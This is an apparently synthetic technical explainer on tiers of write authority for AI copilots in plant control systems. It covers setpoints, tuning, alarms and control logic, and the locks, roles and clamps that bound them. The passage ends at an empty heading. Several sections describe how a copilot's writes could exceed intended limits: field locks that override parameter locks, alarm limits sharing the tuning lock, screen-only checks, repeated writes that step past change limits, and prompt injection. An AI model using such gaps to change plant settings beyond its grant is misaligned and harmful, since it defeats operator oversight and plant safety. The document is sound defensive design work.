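# Levels of write authority for AI copilots in plant control systems, and the controller limits that bound them

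## How a process plant is controlled and what a write changes

A process plant makes products such as fuels, chemicals, medicines or clean water by passing materials through vessels and pipes at controlled temperatures, pressures and flows. Large plants usually control these conditions with a distributed control system (DCS), which consists of networked controllers, operator screens and engineering tools. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute, lists oil refining, power generation, water treatment and pharmaceutical processing among the industries that use a DCS.

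Vendors have begun to add copilots to these systems. A copilot is an assistant built on a large language model that helps operators or control engineers. Some copilots only read plant data and give advice, but a plant could also give a copilot tools that write to the DCS. A write is any change to a value, setting or program in the control system. Writes fall into four tiers of authority: setpoints, tuning, alarms and configuration, and control logic. Writes in each tier change a different part of the control loop or the system around it.

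### The control loop and the example reactor

In a reactor where the chemical reaction gives off heat, cooling water may run through a jacket around the vessel, with a valve controlling the flow. If the operators want the reactor at 150 °C, that temperature is the setpoint. A sensor measures the actual temperature and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with the setpoint and calculates an output, the signal that goes to the valve. An actuator moves the valve, the coolant flow changes, and some time later the temperature responds. The controller then repeats the calculation with a new reading. According to NIST, the cycle times of such loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

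The controller's output is only the signal sent to the valve. In *Industrial Process Control Systems*, Alford and Buckbee (2020) warn new engineers that the valve's actual position may be quite different from the figure on the screen.

The reactor's numbers are invented for illustration:

| Item | Value | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | 150 °C | Temperature controller |
| Operating envelope | 140 to 160 °C | The plant's operating rules |
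| High alarm | 165 °C | DCS |
| Trip | 180 °C | Separate safety system |
| Coolant valve at steady state | 40% open | Controller output |
| Gain, integral time, derivative time | 2, 10 minutes, 1 minute | Temperature controller |

The operating envelope is the range of conditions within which the plant's owners have judged it safe and acceptable to run. It is set out on paper, and the controller does not apply it unless engineers also enter limits there, called clamps. The high alarm alerts an operator, who must then act. The trip is an automatic shutdown that needs no operator action and is carried out by a system separate from the DCS. Alford and Buckbee describe this system as a parallel control system, generally on dedicated hardware or specialised controllers, whose purpose is to put the process into a safe state. They give reactors with strongly heat-producing reactions as a typical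 case where one is used. At 180 °C, the example plant's safety system shuts off the reactor's feed and opens the coolant valve fully.

One more feature of the plant matters later. A rule in the DCS's control logic shuts the feed valve if the coolant pump stops.

### The PID formula

Most controllers turn the gap between measurement and setpoint into an output with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) calculation. Emerson's *Key Features of the DeltaV PID Function Block* (2022), a white paper from a large DCS vendor, calls PID the dominant technique for feedback control and a standard function in every commercial DCS. In its common textbook form the calculation is:

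output = bias + K × [ e + (1/Ti) × ∫ e dt + Td × de/dt ]

Here e is the error, which for the cooled reactor is the measured temperature minus the setpoint, because a hotter reactor needs a wider valve opening. A loop that drives a heater would reverse the sign. The bias is the output from which the calculation starts, K is the gain, Ti is the integral time and Td is the derivative time. Tuning means choosing K, Ti and Td, which determine how strongly and how fast the controller reacts.

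The proportional term responds to the present error. If the reactor warms from 150 to 153 °C, a gain of 2 opens the valve by 6 percentage points. That may not be enough, and the proportional term alone would leave the temperature somewhat off target. The integral term corrects this by adding up past error. If the reactor stays 3 °C too hot for 10 minutes, the integral term opens the valve by another 6 points and keeps opening it until the error is gone. The derivative term responds to the speed of change. While the temperature climbs at 1 °C a minute, it contributes 2 points, so the valve opens further while the disturbance is still growing. Many controllers apply the derivative term to the measurement alone, so that a sudden change of setpoint does not jolt the valve.

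Vendors write the formula differently, so the same three numbers can mean different things. Beall's *Interesting and Useful Features of the DeltaV PID Controller* lists three common forms: parallel, series and standard (also called ISA), which is the form used above. Rockwell Automation's *Process Proportional + Integral + Derivative (PPID)*, the reference page for the PID instruction in some of the company's current controllers, describes two options. "Dependent gains" is the standard form, and "independent gains" gives each term its own multiplier. Suppose the example reactor's sensor has a range of 100 to 200 °C, so that one degree is one percent of range. An integral setting of 10 then means an integral time of 10 minutes under dependent gains, but a rate of 10 per minute under independent gains, which makes the integral action fifty times as fast. Units also differ. The PID block in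 Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), a manual for field instruments that can run control loops themselves, takes its integral time in seconds, while Rockwell's instruction takes it in minutes.

### Controller modes

A controller does not always calculate its own output, and it does not always take its setpoint from the same place. Its mode settles both questions. Rosemount defines the four modes that matter most here as follows:

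| Mode | Source of the setpoint | Source of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | None needed: the setpoint has no effect on the output | Operator |
| Automatic | Operator | PID calculation |
| Cascade | Another control block | PID calculation |
| Remote cascade | A host computer | PID calculation |

Alford and Buckbee report that as many as 30% of industrial controllers run in manual mode, and they attribute this partly to poor tuning. When a person or program writes a new setpoint to a controller in manual mode, the displayed setpoint changes but the valve does not move.

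Cascade mode links controllers in a chain. In Alford and Buckbee's example, the output of a heat exchanger's temperature controller is the setpoint of a second controller, which regulates the flow of steam. This inner flow loop reacts to disturbances in the steam supply before they change the temperature.

In remote cascade mode, a host computer outside the controller supplies the setpoint by writing a target into a dedicated parameter of the block, and it has to keep writing it. If good values stop arriving within a set time, the controller leaves the mode and, in the case Rosemount describes, falls back to automatic, where the operator controls the setpoint again. Engineers call this mode shedding. A thread on Emerson's user forum, *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, describes the same mechanism in that company's DeltaV system. Rosemount also has a remote output mode, in which the host computer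 supplies the block's output directly and bypasses the PID calculation.

People and programs can also change the mode. In Rockwell Automation's *Operating Modes*, either the operator or a user program selects manual, automatic or cascade, depending on which has control of the loop at the time.

### The parts of a distributed control system

The controllers carry out the control calculations in real time and handle the signals to and from the plant. Yokogawa, a Japanese vendor, calls its controllers field control stations. Controllers run without anyone watching, and one with a valid setpoint keeps the reactor at temperature even if every screen in the control room fails.

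Yokogawa's *Integrated Production Control System CENTUM VP System Overview (HMI Overview)* (2011) shows the usual layout of an operator station. Each loop has a faceplate, a small panel with the measurement, setpoint, output and mode, where an operator types a new setpoint or takes a valve into manual. A second screen for the loop, the tuning view, shows the PID settings, the alarm thresholds, and the limits on setpoint and output. An operator station can therefore display items from three of the four tiers side by side. Permissions, the rules about who may write to a given item, determine whether the person at the station may change them.

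Engineers build and alter the control system at the engineering station. There they configure alarms and write the control logic, the program that calculates valve settings from measurements. Siemens's PCS 7, for instance, represents this logic as diagrams called Continuous Function Charts. Editing a diagram does not affect the plant until a download loads the new logic into a controller, replacing the logic that was running.

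The division between the stations is looser for alarms than for logic. Engineers set alarm thresholds during the engineering stage, but the values in a running Yokogawa system can differ from the originals. Yokogawa supplies a function that compares the two sets, displays the differences and can restore the engineers' values.

### Copilots and earlier optimising software

Software has adjusted plants from a level above the controllers for decades. The best-known kind is model predictive control (MPC), which Alford and Buckbee describe as using mathematical models of how the process behaves, and its known constraints, to pursue an objective such as higher output. The MPC drives the setpoints of the ordinary controllers beneath it. Specialist engineers build the model and decide at installation which setpoints the MPC may drive. If the MPC is wrong about the process, it can send bad values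 only to those setpoints.

A copilot has no such built-in list. It takes requests in ordinary language, reads documents and plant data, and produces an answer or an action. The tools that the plant connects to it determine what it can write, and one general-purpose tool could cover thousands of items of very different kinds.

Most products on sale in 2026 do not write to a running plant. Emerson offers an assistant that answers questions about its control systems with step-by-step recommendations. Honeywell (2026) launched an assistant for control room operators in March, after pilots with partners including Chevron and TotalEnergies. It uses language models to analyse site data and warn of trouble, and the operator decides how to respond. In the pilots, the warnings came on average 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have sounded.

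Siemens announced an engineering agent for PCS 7 on November 25, 2026. It explains and checks existing control logic, creates new logic from equipment lists, and fills in settings such as alarm limits. These tasks belong to the third and fourth tiers, but the agent does them in the engineering environment, separate from the running plant, and engineers review the results before anything goes into production.

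Honeywell's next platform goes further by allowing some action without an operator in between, such as replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value, according to the trade report *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (Control Global, June 2026). A small language model helps turn written procedures into automated instructions in advance, and the plant's own experts verify each situation before operators can use it. Colin Hams, Honeywell's offering manager, said this is because AI "can be flawed and hallucinating problems".

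### One write at each tier

Suppose the example plant's copilot has tools for all four tiers and makes one write at each while the reactor is steady at 150 °C.

The write raises the setpoint to 155 °C. The error is now −5 °C, so the proportional term closes the coolant valve from 40% to 30% open, the integral term begins to close it further, and the reactor warms towards the new target. The effect starts at once, and the operator can see it on the faceplate.

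The write raises the controller's gain from 2 to 6. The valve does not move when the gain changes, because there is no error to multiply and, by default, controllers such as Rockwell Automation's keep their output from jumping. At the next disturbance, a 3 °C rise initially opens the valve by 18 points instead of 6. If that response is too strong for this reactor, the temperature will swing around the setpoint.

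A write can raise a reactor's high-temperature alarm from 165 to 175 °C. This does not move the valve or change the temperature, either immediately or later. But if the reactor overheats, the alarm will alert the operator 5 °C below the 180 °C trip point instead of 15 °C below it.

Finally, it downloads a new version of the control logic, in which the coolant pump rule waits 60 seconds before shutting the feed, perhaps because someone had complained of needless shutdowns. The setpoint, gain and alarm values are unchanged, and the screens look the same. No one sees the difference until the pump fails, and then the reactor receives another minute of feed with no coolant flowing.

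These four writes can look much alike on the network. On the fieldbus network that Rosemount describes, setpoint changes, tuning changes and downloads all travel as unscheduled transfers, the class of message that carries user-initiated communication. The setpoint, the gain and the alarm threshold are also parameters of a single PID block, so a technician who knows the block's name can reach any of them. A copilot with a tool that writes a given value to a given parameter can therefore move from the first tier to the third by changing the parameter name in its request.

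## How control systems decide who may change what

If a copilot's tool can write any value to any parameter, the control system has to reject the writes that the plant's owners did not intend to allow, which it does mainly through permissions. A copilot's write authority is the set of items its permissions let it change, which might be one setpoint, every setpoint in the reactor area, or the control logic as well.

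### Authority, automation and clamps

Write authority differs from the level of automation, which concerns who makes the decision. If the example plant's copilot calculates that 152 °C would give a better yield than 150 °C, it could show the figure to the operator to type in, prepare the write and wait for the operator's approval, or write the new setpoint without asking. The software takes over more of the decision with each option, but the same setpoint changes. A high tier of write authority can also go with little automation, as with Siemens's engineering agent, which only drafts control logic for engineers to review.

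Write permission also doesn't depend on the value being written. If the copilot may write to the reactor's setpoint, the permission allows both 155 °C and 255 °C. A clamp reduces the 255 °C to an acceptable value, and it applies to every sender.

Tong Zhang, a physicist who works on particle accelerator controls, asked colleagues in August 2023 whether finely graded write permissions would make it safe to let machine-learning code adjust an accelerator. Einstein-Curtis (2023), in *Safely proceeding machine learning applications*, replied that a controller should not be able to produce a damaging output. He distrusted access controls as a primary safeguard because they are outside the controller, but he valued them for catching configuration errors, such as a write to the wrong variable. In a process plant, permissions can also stop a write to the wrong item, but a clamp is needed to limit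 a wrong value sent to the right item.

### Four tests for ranking a write

Permissions should reflect how much harm a write can do. One test is how much of the plant the write affects. A new reactor setpoint affects one loop and whatever lies downstream of it, while a download to a controller may change every loop it runs.

Changes also differ in how soon their effects show. An operator can object to a setpoint change straight away. If a gain changed on Monday causes trouble only on Thursday, people may not connect the swinging temperature with the change.

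How easily someone can undo a write depends on whether the setting can be restored and whether the plant recovers. Settings are often easy to restore. The DeltaV control system records the old and new values when a user changes a parameter, according to Emerson's *DeltaV Capabilities for Electronic Records Management and Data Integrity* (2017), so an engineer can look up the previous gain and write it back. For engineered items, Emerson's *Version Control and Audit Trail* (2026) describes an optional product that rolls back a single item or the whole configuration database. The restored program then needs another download to reach the controller. Restoring a setting may not reverse its effects on the plant, such as damage to a batch that spent an hour at the wrong temperature.

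The last test is whether the write weakens another safeguard. Raising the reactor's high alarm does, because the operator is warned later. Vendors already restrict some writes of this kind. According to the forum thread *Restrict SIS Online Changes*, DeltaV's safety controllers can, from version 14, block changes to a trip limit while they are locked, though they still accept a reset. Emerson's version control product can also block the download of a safety program until one to five people have signed for it, depending on how reliable the safety function has to be.

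| Tier | Reach | When the effect shows | Undoing it | Effect on other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoints | One loop and the process downstream | At once, on the faceplate | Write the old value back; the product may already be off-specification | Usually none, though the plant may run closer to an alarm or trip |
| Tuning | One loop, in every later disturbance | At the next disturbance | Write the old gains back, if someone has traced the problem to them | Indirect: a poorly tuned loop lets the temperature stray further |
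| Alarms and configuration | One alarm, or every function that uses the setting | Often only in an abnormal event | Easy to restore, but hard to notice | Direct: a warning comes late or a limit moves |
| Control logic | Up to everything the controller runs | At once for some changes, after years for others | Needs the earlier version and a second download | Can remove a protective rule altogether |

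The tests can give different rankings. An alarm threshold usually affects one loop and is as easy to restore as a setpoint, so by those tests it would belong beside the first tier. It ranks above tuning because a bad threshold can go unnoticed until the emergency the alarm is meant to signal. An individual item can also need a higher grade than the rest of its tier. Setting the gain to zero, for example, would stop the reactor's controller from responding to temperature, which is worse than a small change to most alarms. The tier gives a class of items its starting grade, and the plant's engineers still have to look for exceptions.

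### Locks and keys in DeltaV

Control systems graded write authority long before anyone proposed connecting a language model to them. Emerson's *DeltaV Capabilities for Electronic Records Management and Data Integrity* (2025) describes how the DeltaV control system does this with locks and keys. An administrator assigns items to locks and gives each user account a set of keys. The system accepts a write only from an account that holds the matching key. An item can be a parameter, such as a controller's GAIN, a field within a parameter, such as its current value (CV), or a system function, such as a download. Administrators can also grant access by plant area, so an account might hold keys for the reactor but none for the boiler.

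The locks seem to be ranked, judging by their names. The Control lock covers what operators change during normal operation, including setpoints. Restricted Control covers actions that a site may reserve for supervisors, and Tuning covers controller gains. Other locks, such as Can Configure and System Admin, protect engineering and administrative functions.

Dusing, writing on Emerson's user forum in *Operator Functionality Control (Disallow Download, Allow Upload, Disallow DeltaV Operate Configure)*, gives Can Configure as the default lock for both changing the configuration database and uploading, which copies changes made in the running controllers back into that database. Downloading is a separate function, and a site can give it its own lock. Sites change such defaults, so a more reliable check is Watchit, a small DeltaV program. When a user enters a parameter's path, Watchit's "May I?"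 button shows the assigned locks, the key needed to write to the parameter, and whether the current user holds that key. An engineer logged in under a copilot's account could use it to test what that account can change.

Separate locks let a site divide authority. Emerson's *Best Practices for DeltaV Cyber-Security* (2013) points out that a site can let engineers change the configuration without letting them download it or operate the plant. A copilot with the same rights could prepare a new version of the coolant pump rule but could not put it into the controller.

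Some functions depend on each other, however. Dusing wanted operators to be able to upload but not edit the configuration, and found that removing their right to change the database also stopped them from uploading. Another forum member explained that an upload is itself a change to the database. That member also thought letting operators upload was risky, because most would not know which values to select from a long list of changes. A copilot that could upload would raise a similar concern, because it could save a temporary gain change to the plant's stored configuration.

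### Permissions in other systems and standards

ABB's 800xA system extends the Windows security model. ABB's *System 800xA Administration and Security* (2013) treats permissions and point of control as separate functions. Permissions such as Operate, Tune and Configure distinguish kinds of change. Point of control assigns responsibility for a section of the plant, which can pass from one operator to another. Two people with identical permissions may therefore have different rights over the same reactor at the same time. A plant could use point of control to give a copilot responsibility for a section during a particular task and take it back afterwards.

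A copilot's tools may reach the control system through OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging industrial data. Its specification defines common roles. An Observer can read data, an Operator can also write some live values, and an Engineer can read and write configuration data. Other roles cover server administration and security. Each item can have its own permissions for each role, and a server can assign roles based on the connecting application as well as the user. The specification lets vendors and plants decide which items each role may write, so an Operator can have quite different permissions on different servers.

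IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Part 3-3 sets requirements for whole systems at four security levels, and its authorisation requirement grows with the level:

| Security level | What the control system must be able to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Enforce the permissions assigned to human users, in support of separate duties and least privilege |
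| 2 | Do the same for software and devices, and map permissions to roles |
| 3 | Let a supervisor override a permission for a limited time |
| 4 | Require two people's approval for actions that could seriously affect the process |

Least privilege means that each user gets only the rights the job needs. For a copilot, the important step is from level 1 to level 2, which extends permission enforcement from people to software. Automation World's *Emerson DCS Earns Cybersecurity Certification* reports that DeltaV was certified under a level 1 scheme that assesses systems against Part 3-3. Such a certificate is evidence that the system can control what people do. Anyone connecting a copilot would need separate evidence that the system also enforces permissions on software.

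Some controllers also block changes when they are in certain modes. ABB's programmable controllers have "Locked" and "Operational" modes that prevent downloads, online program changes and the forcing of variables. This protects the fourth tier well, provided that the copilot cannot also change the mode.

### An alarm limit behind the tuning lock

In DeltaV, the parameters HI_LIM and LO_LIM hold a loop's high and low alarm limits. Martin v. Bergeijk, answering a question in the forum thread *Parameter Lock*, thought the Tuning lock protects both by default. If he is right, a plant that gives its copilot the Tuning key to adjust the reactor's gain also lets the copilot raise the high alarm limit from 165 to 175 °C.

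The grouping makes sense for human users, because the control engineer who tunes a loop often also looks after its alarm limits. But locks based on people's jobs do not necessarily reflect the consequences of a mistake. The alarm limit belongs in the third tier because of when the results of changing it appear and how the change affects other safeguards.

To fix this, v. Bergeijk suggested moving the two parameters to another lock, such as Restricted Control. The new lock then applies to every parameter with either name. A second contributor warned that another type of module may have a parameter with the same name that operators do need to access, in which case the site may have to create a uniquely named parameter for one of the module types.

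DeltaV security locks cannot distinguish alarms by priority either. In *Add a security lock associated to value of the Alarm / Priority field*, MP asked how to restrict changes for critical alarms only. Andre Dicaire, a frequent contributor to the forum, answered that DeltaV security depends solely on the name of the parameter or field. He suggested restricting all the alarm limits, or adding logic that continually overwrites a critical limit with a value from a better-protected parameter.

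Another reply in that thread described a site that had added a check to an operator screen that required an extra key to disable a critical alarm. The check worked only on that screen, so a person with the ordinary key could still disable the alarm from an engineering tool, and so could a copilot whose tool writes directly to the parameter.

Stand-alone controllers can have the same weakness. Honeywell's UDC2500 controller has a graded lockout that blocks calibration first, then most configuration, and at its highest setting locks as much as it can (Honeywell, 2007). The lockout covers only the keyboard on the front of the device, so changes can still be made at every setting over the communications link, which a copilot would use.

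### A field lock that overrides a parameter lock

A write in DeltaV goes to a particular field of a parameter. Changing the gain, for example, means writing to the CV field of GAIN. The system first checks for a lock on the field. It checks for a lock on the parameter only if the field has no lock, and it uses a default lock if neither has one.

In *Parameter security and field security rules*, Senthilkrishnan describes a project where a field and its parameter had different security levels. Dicaire replied by quoting a warning from Emerson's documentation. In its example, a site restricts GAIN but leaves the CV field less restricted, so users with the lesser access can change the gain.

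Suppose the example plant's administrator puts GAIN behind the Tuning lock and later puts the CV field behind the Control lock so that operators can change setpoints. The copilot holds only the Control key. When it writes a gain of 6 to the CV field of GAIN, the system finds the Control lock on the field and the write succeeds. The list of parameter locks still shows GAIN behind Tuning, so someone reviewing that list would think the copilot cannot change it.

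James Henry wanted to stop operators from changing alarm limits, but locking the limit parameters seemed to have no effect. Locking the CV field did protect the limits, but it also prevented operators from changing setpoints and silencing the alarm horn. Other forum members told him to check whether CV already had a field lock, and he solved the problem with their advice.

Mismatched field locks can also let a user perform only half of an action. *Field/Parameter Security and Simulate* describes a system where supervisors could switch on a block's simulation mode, in which an entered value replaces the real signal, but could not set the value. The paper considers this probably as bad as letting them do both. In the example reactor, simulating the temperature input would leave the controller acting on an invented temperature, so a copilot should not be able to switch on simulation or set the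 simulated value.

These cases show that a written list of locks is poor evidence of what a copilot can do. Plant staff need to test the copilot's account on the actual paths, including paths to items it should not reach.

### Accounts for copilots

When a write arrives, the control system checks the account that sent it. It cannot distinguish a value the operator typed from one produced by a program using the operator's login, so a copilot with that login has all of the operator's rights. In DeltaV, according to the forum thread *User Manager & DeltaV Operate Configure*, a user has a single set of keys, whether the administrator assigned them directly or through a group. If the reactor's operator also holds the Tuning key and the keys for five other units, a copilot that needs to change only one setpoint gets those keys too. The event record would also show the operator's name beside every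 write the copilot made.

With a separate account, the administrator can give the copilot fewer keys than anyone in the control room has, and can disable it without locking out the operator. Emerson advises against shared logins for people, and its *Zero Trust Maturity Model* counts services and applications as identities, just like operators and engineers. The company lists least privilege throughout DeltaV among its planned improvements, which suggests that some accounts now have more rights than they need.

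However, a separate account for the copilot can let operators make changes they are not permitted to make themselves. If the copilot holds the Tuning key and an operator does not, the operator can ask the copilot to raise the reactor's gain, and the control system will accept the write because the copilot's account has the right key. To prevent this, the plant could accept a write only when both the copilot and the person who asked for it have permission. Software outside the language model would have to check both permissions, because a persuasive request might lead the model to skip the check.

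A plant can also keep a person involved in the decision. DeltaV can require a confirmer and a verifier for an operator's action, each with a user name, a password and the right key for the area. Emerson's 2017 paper describes this requirement for actions taken in particular operator and engineering applications. A plant whose copilot writes by another route would need to check whether the requirement still applies.

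### The December 2025 joint guidance

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries, its own included, have published advice on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary and covers machine learning and AI agents as well as language models. It grades AI systems by how they affect control:

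| What the AI system does | What the agencies advise |
|---|---|
| Makes recommendations (more passive systems) | Put the recommendations through the plant's existing change management process |
| Directly influences control | Use caution, because problems can escalate before operators notice them |
| Updates control logic | Add points where a person can intervene, using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state |

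In the example plant, whenever two thermometers disagree, an intervention point could halt an update to the coolant pump rule until an engineer checks it.

This grading combines the level of automation with write authority. Moving from recommending to influencing control changes who acts, and moving to updating logic changes what the AI system can alter. A copilot that drafts new logic for an engineer to review would count as fairly passive, even though its drafts concern the fourth tier. Alarm changes don't clearly fit any of the three grades, so a plant that followed the grades literally might treat those changes too lightly.

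The agencies are more direct about autonomy, advising owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop because of safety and the delays that AI systems can introduce. They also want a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. Because language models can invent plausible but false information, the agencies conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. That would rule out letting a copilot decide whether the example reactor can do without its 165 °C alarm.

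The guidance also supports separate accounts. It recommends that owners log AI decisions under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines, and it warns of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the model reads. A copilot that follows a planted instruction acts with whatever permissions its account has.

The agencies also recommend designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system persistent access into it, which is hard to reconcile with any copilot that writes. A copilot that only advises can work on exported data, but one that changes even a single setpoint needs a path back into the network, and the plant then has to protect that path.

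## Setpoint changes inside an operating envelope

A copilot that changes only setpoints has the least authority of any copilot that writes to a plant, provided its targets stay within a range that engineers have already reviewed. Plants keep several such ranges, one inside another, so a temperature can be within one range but outside a narrower one.

### Nested ranges in the example reactor

| Range | Example reactor | What it describes | What happens at its edge |
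|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operating range | 148 to 152 °C | Ordinary variation around a setpoint of 150 °C | Nothing |
| Setpoint limits | 145 to 155 °C | Targets that the controller accepts | The controller refuses or reduces the request |
| Operating envelope | 140 to 160 °C | Temperatures that the operating procedures allow | Operators bring the temperature back |
| Safe operating limits | 130 to 170 °C | Temperatures beyond which serious harm could follow quickly | Operators act immediately, after a warning from the high alarm at 165 °C |
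| Trip | 180 °C | The point of automatic shutdown | The safety system shuts off the feed and opens the coolant valve |

The setpoint limits apply to the target temperature, while the other ranges apply to the measured temperature, which varies around the target. There has to be a gap between the setpoint limits and the envelope to allow for this variation. With the setpoint at 155 °C and ordinary variation of 2 °C either way, the reactor runs between 153 and 157 °C. That leaves 3 °C below the top of the envelope for disturbances and for overshoot, in which the temperature rises past a new target before settling. If the upper setpoint limit were 160 °C, a reactor held at that target would be outside its envelope about half the time.

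Lower temperature limits matter too, because the reaction slows down in a cold reactor and unreacted feed builds up. If the reactor then warms, the accumulated feed can react quickly and release heat faster than the cooling jacket can remove it.

The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers* (2017), a guide for drug manufacturers, defines the normal operating range as a region around the target that contains common operational variability. Unlike the others, this range moves with the setpoint. At a setpoint of 153 °C, it would run from 151 to 155 °C.

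### How engineers set the limits

The American Petroleum Institute's (API) recommended practice RP 584 describes a method for setting integrity operating windows in oil refineries and petrochemical plants. These windows are limits on process variables such as temperature or acidity. If a variable stays outside its window for long enough, the equipment may be damaged. API first published RP 584 in 2014 and issued the current edition in December 2021, according to the trade journal Inspectioneering.

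In *Implementing an 'Integrity Operating Window' Program*, Davis explains the three kinds of limit in RP 584. Beyond a critical limit, which some companies call a safe operating limit, equipment can deteriorate quickly and operators must respond immediately. Beyond a standard limit, damage takes longer, as when a heater tube runs too hot and eventually fails. Informational limits help specialists predict how long equipment will last, and usually need no response from operators.

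A team of corrosion, materials, mechanical and process engineers sets these limits. The team first lists the ways the process could damage the equipment and ranks each possible failure by likelihood and consequences. It then checks whether existing alarms and instruments would show that a limit had been crossed, and decides which of the three kinds each limit should be. The remaining steps are to write down the response to each breach, train the staff, link the limits to the plant's other procedures and review them later.

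Integrity windows protect equipment, so the reactor's envelope must also account for the chemistry and the product. Corrosion specialists might set a standard limit of 163 °C for the vessel wall, while chemists find too many impurities in the product above 160 °C. The plant's owners would then set the top of the envelope at 160 °C, and the control engineers would choose setpoint limits inside it.

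Time is harder to build into a setpoint limit. A controller that accepts 155 °C for an hour will accept it for a year, even if a corrosion specialist would object after three months. Ranges also go out of date. Davis gives the example of a change in the sulfur content of crude oil, which can cause damage in places the engineers had not expected. Hall (2024), in *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment*, reports that sites often define the windows without a full programme to manage them, and that sites with a programme do not always keep it going. A copilot at such a site could stay within every controller limit and still run the plant in conditions that the site's specialists would no longer approve.

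### Operating a plant and changing it

US law separates operating a plant from changing it. The federal process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119 (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*), applies, with some exemptions, to plants with more than a threshold quantity of certain toxic or reactive chemicals, or with about 4.5 tonnes or more of flammable gas or liquid. It requires employers to record safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature and pressure, and to evaluate the consequences of deviations. Their written procedures must also give operating limits and the steps for correcting or avoiding a deviation.

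Before changing chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer must follow a written process called management of change. It covers the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. Replacing a part with one that meets the same specification is exempt.

Under the non-mandatory guidance attached to the rule, operators must have the flexibility to maintain safe operation within the established parameters, but "any operation outside of these parameters requires review and approval". If the rule covers the example plant, an operator can move the setpoint from 150 to 155 °C without a review, but needs one before running the reactor at 162 °C.

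The guidance also counts computer program revisions and changes in alarms and interlocks as equipment changes. (An interlock is a protective rule, such as the one that shuts the reactor's feed valve if the coolant pump stops.) Most writes in the third and fourth tiers therefore need a review that an in-range setpoint move does not. Controller tuning is not on the list, so plant staff have to decide how to treat it.

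The guidance lists experimentation and "changes in operating conditions to improve yield or quality" among the sources of changes in process technology. A copilot that moves the reactor to 152 °C because it has calculated a better yield is making such a change. The passage probably refers to moves outside the established parameters, since operators would otherwise have little flexibility. But a copilot that tries a different temperature every day for a month to find the best yield is running an experiment, and the plant's engineers would have good reason to review the whole series even if every setpoint was in range.

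Connecting the copilot would also count as a change, because it adds software that acts on the process. The plant would have to review that change before the copilot's first write, and could use the review to decide which setpoints it may move and how far.

### Design spaces in drug manufacturing

Drug regulators draw a similar line but define it more exactly. ICH, the body in which regulators and drug companies agree common technical requirements, introduced the design space in its guideline Q8. A design space is the set of combinations of material properties and process settings that a manufacturer has shown will give a product of the right quality. The manufacturer proposes it and the regulator approves it. Working inside it does not count as a change, but moving outside it normally starts a regulatory procedure.

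An example in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations* compares several ways to register the same powder-blending step. One fixes the blender at 20 rpm for 20 minutes. Another sets a design space of 10 to 20 rpm and 15 to 25 minutes, so the manufacturer could switch to 15 rpm for 24 minutes without applying to the regulator.

The European Medicines Agency also distinguishes between variation around a target and deliberate changes to it. To change a target deliberately, the manufacturer needs a proven acceptable range, not just a normal operating range. A proven acceptable range applies to one parameter while the others stay at their targets or within their normal ranges. If the acceptable range for one parameter depends on the value of another, the two belong in a design space together.

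This distinction matters to anyone who sets a copilot's limits from plant history. Suppose a year of records shows the example reactor between 148 and 152 °C, always with the setpoint at 150 °C. The records are good evidence that brief periods at 152 °C do no harm, but they contain no evidence about a month with the setpoint at 152 °C, when ordinary variation would take the reactor up to 154 °C.

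Even a move that needs no regulator's approval may need supervision. The agency expects a company's own quality system to manage changes of target within a proven acceptable range. How much companies should tell regulators about such moves has been disputed. A draft of ICH Q11, a later guideline on making drug substances, suggested that companies could explain how they would manage movements within a design space. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, objected that this went further than Q8, under which such movement is not a change and needs no regulatory action.

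### Testing the case for the lowest tier

The process safety rule and the design space support the same argument about copilots. If the copilot writes a setpoint of 153 °C to the example reactor, engineers reviewed that temperature long before. The write is easy to see and undo, and the PID calculation, the alarm and the trip work as before. Operators are already allowed to make this kind of change, whereas a write in a higher tier changes how the plant reacts to trouble or warns people about it.

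But operators have that freedom partly because of what they know. The process safety rule requires employers to train them in the process and its procedures, with a refresher at least every three years. An operator who has heard that today's feed is unusually reactive may keep the reactor well below 155 °C. A copilot without that information has no basis for choosing one end of the range over the other, so a plant might reasonably give it narrower limits than its operators, such as 148 to 153 °C.

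The review was also based on a particular phase of operation. The rule requires separate instructions for start-up, normal operation, temporary operation and shutdown, because a temperature that suits one phase may not suit another. A setpoint of 150 °C is routine for a reactor in steady production but could be dangerous during start-up if the vessel has filled with cold, unreacted feed. The copilot's permission to write setpoints should therefore lapse outside normal operation.

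Software can also change setpoints far more often than a person would. An operator might move the reactor's setpoint a few times in a shift, but a program could alternate it between 145 and 155 °C every ten minutes, keeping the reactor's temperature swinging without requesting a value outside the limits. In a plant with many loops, setpoints that are each within limits can also be unsafe in combination.

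Some plants also limit the size of each setpoint change. A contributor to the Emerson forum thread *Operator entered SP errors* posted DeltaV code that keeps the setpoint limits within a set distance of the current setpoint. With a tolerance of 3 °C and the example reactor at 150 °C, the controller would accept only setpoints from 147 to 153 °C. This catches a typing error, but it does not stop a program from making a larger change through repeated writes. Once the setpoint has reached 153 °C, the limits move up with it, and a second write can raise it to 155 °C.

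*Narrow and Deep* (2026), which describes a language-model agent for industrial equipment, covers repeated setpoint changes more thoroughly. The agent changes setpoints through a single write path, where the plant's software applies absolute limits, a maximum step, hourly and cumulative limits, and a waiting time between changes. The software then writes the value, reads it back to check it, and records every command, accepted or refused. The test plant is an air-handling system of the kind used for industrial dry rooms, built from commercial equipment.

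With these conditions, setpoint writes still rank below tuning changes, because a good range and a limit on movement deal with most of what can go wrong. Without those limits, the case for putting setpoint writes in the lowest tier is much weaker.

### Software that already writes setpoints

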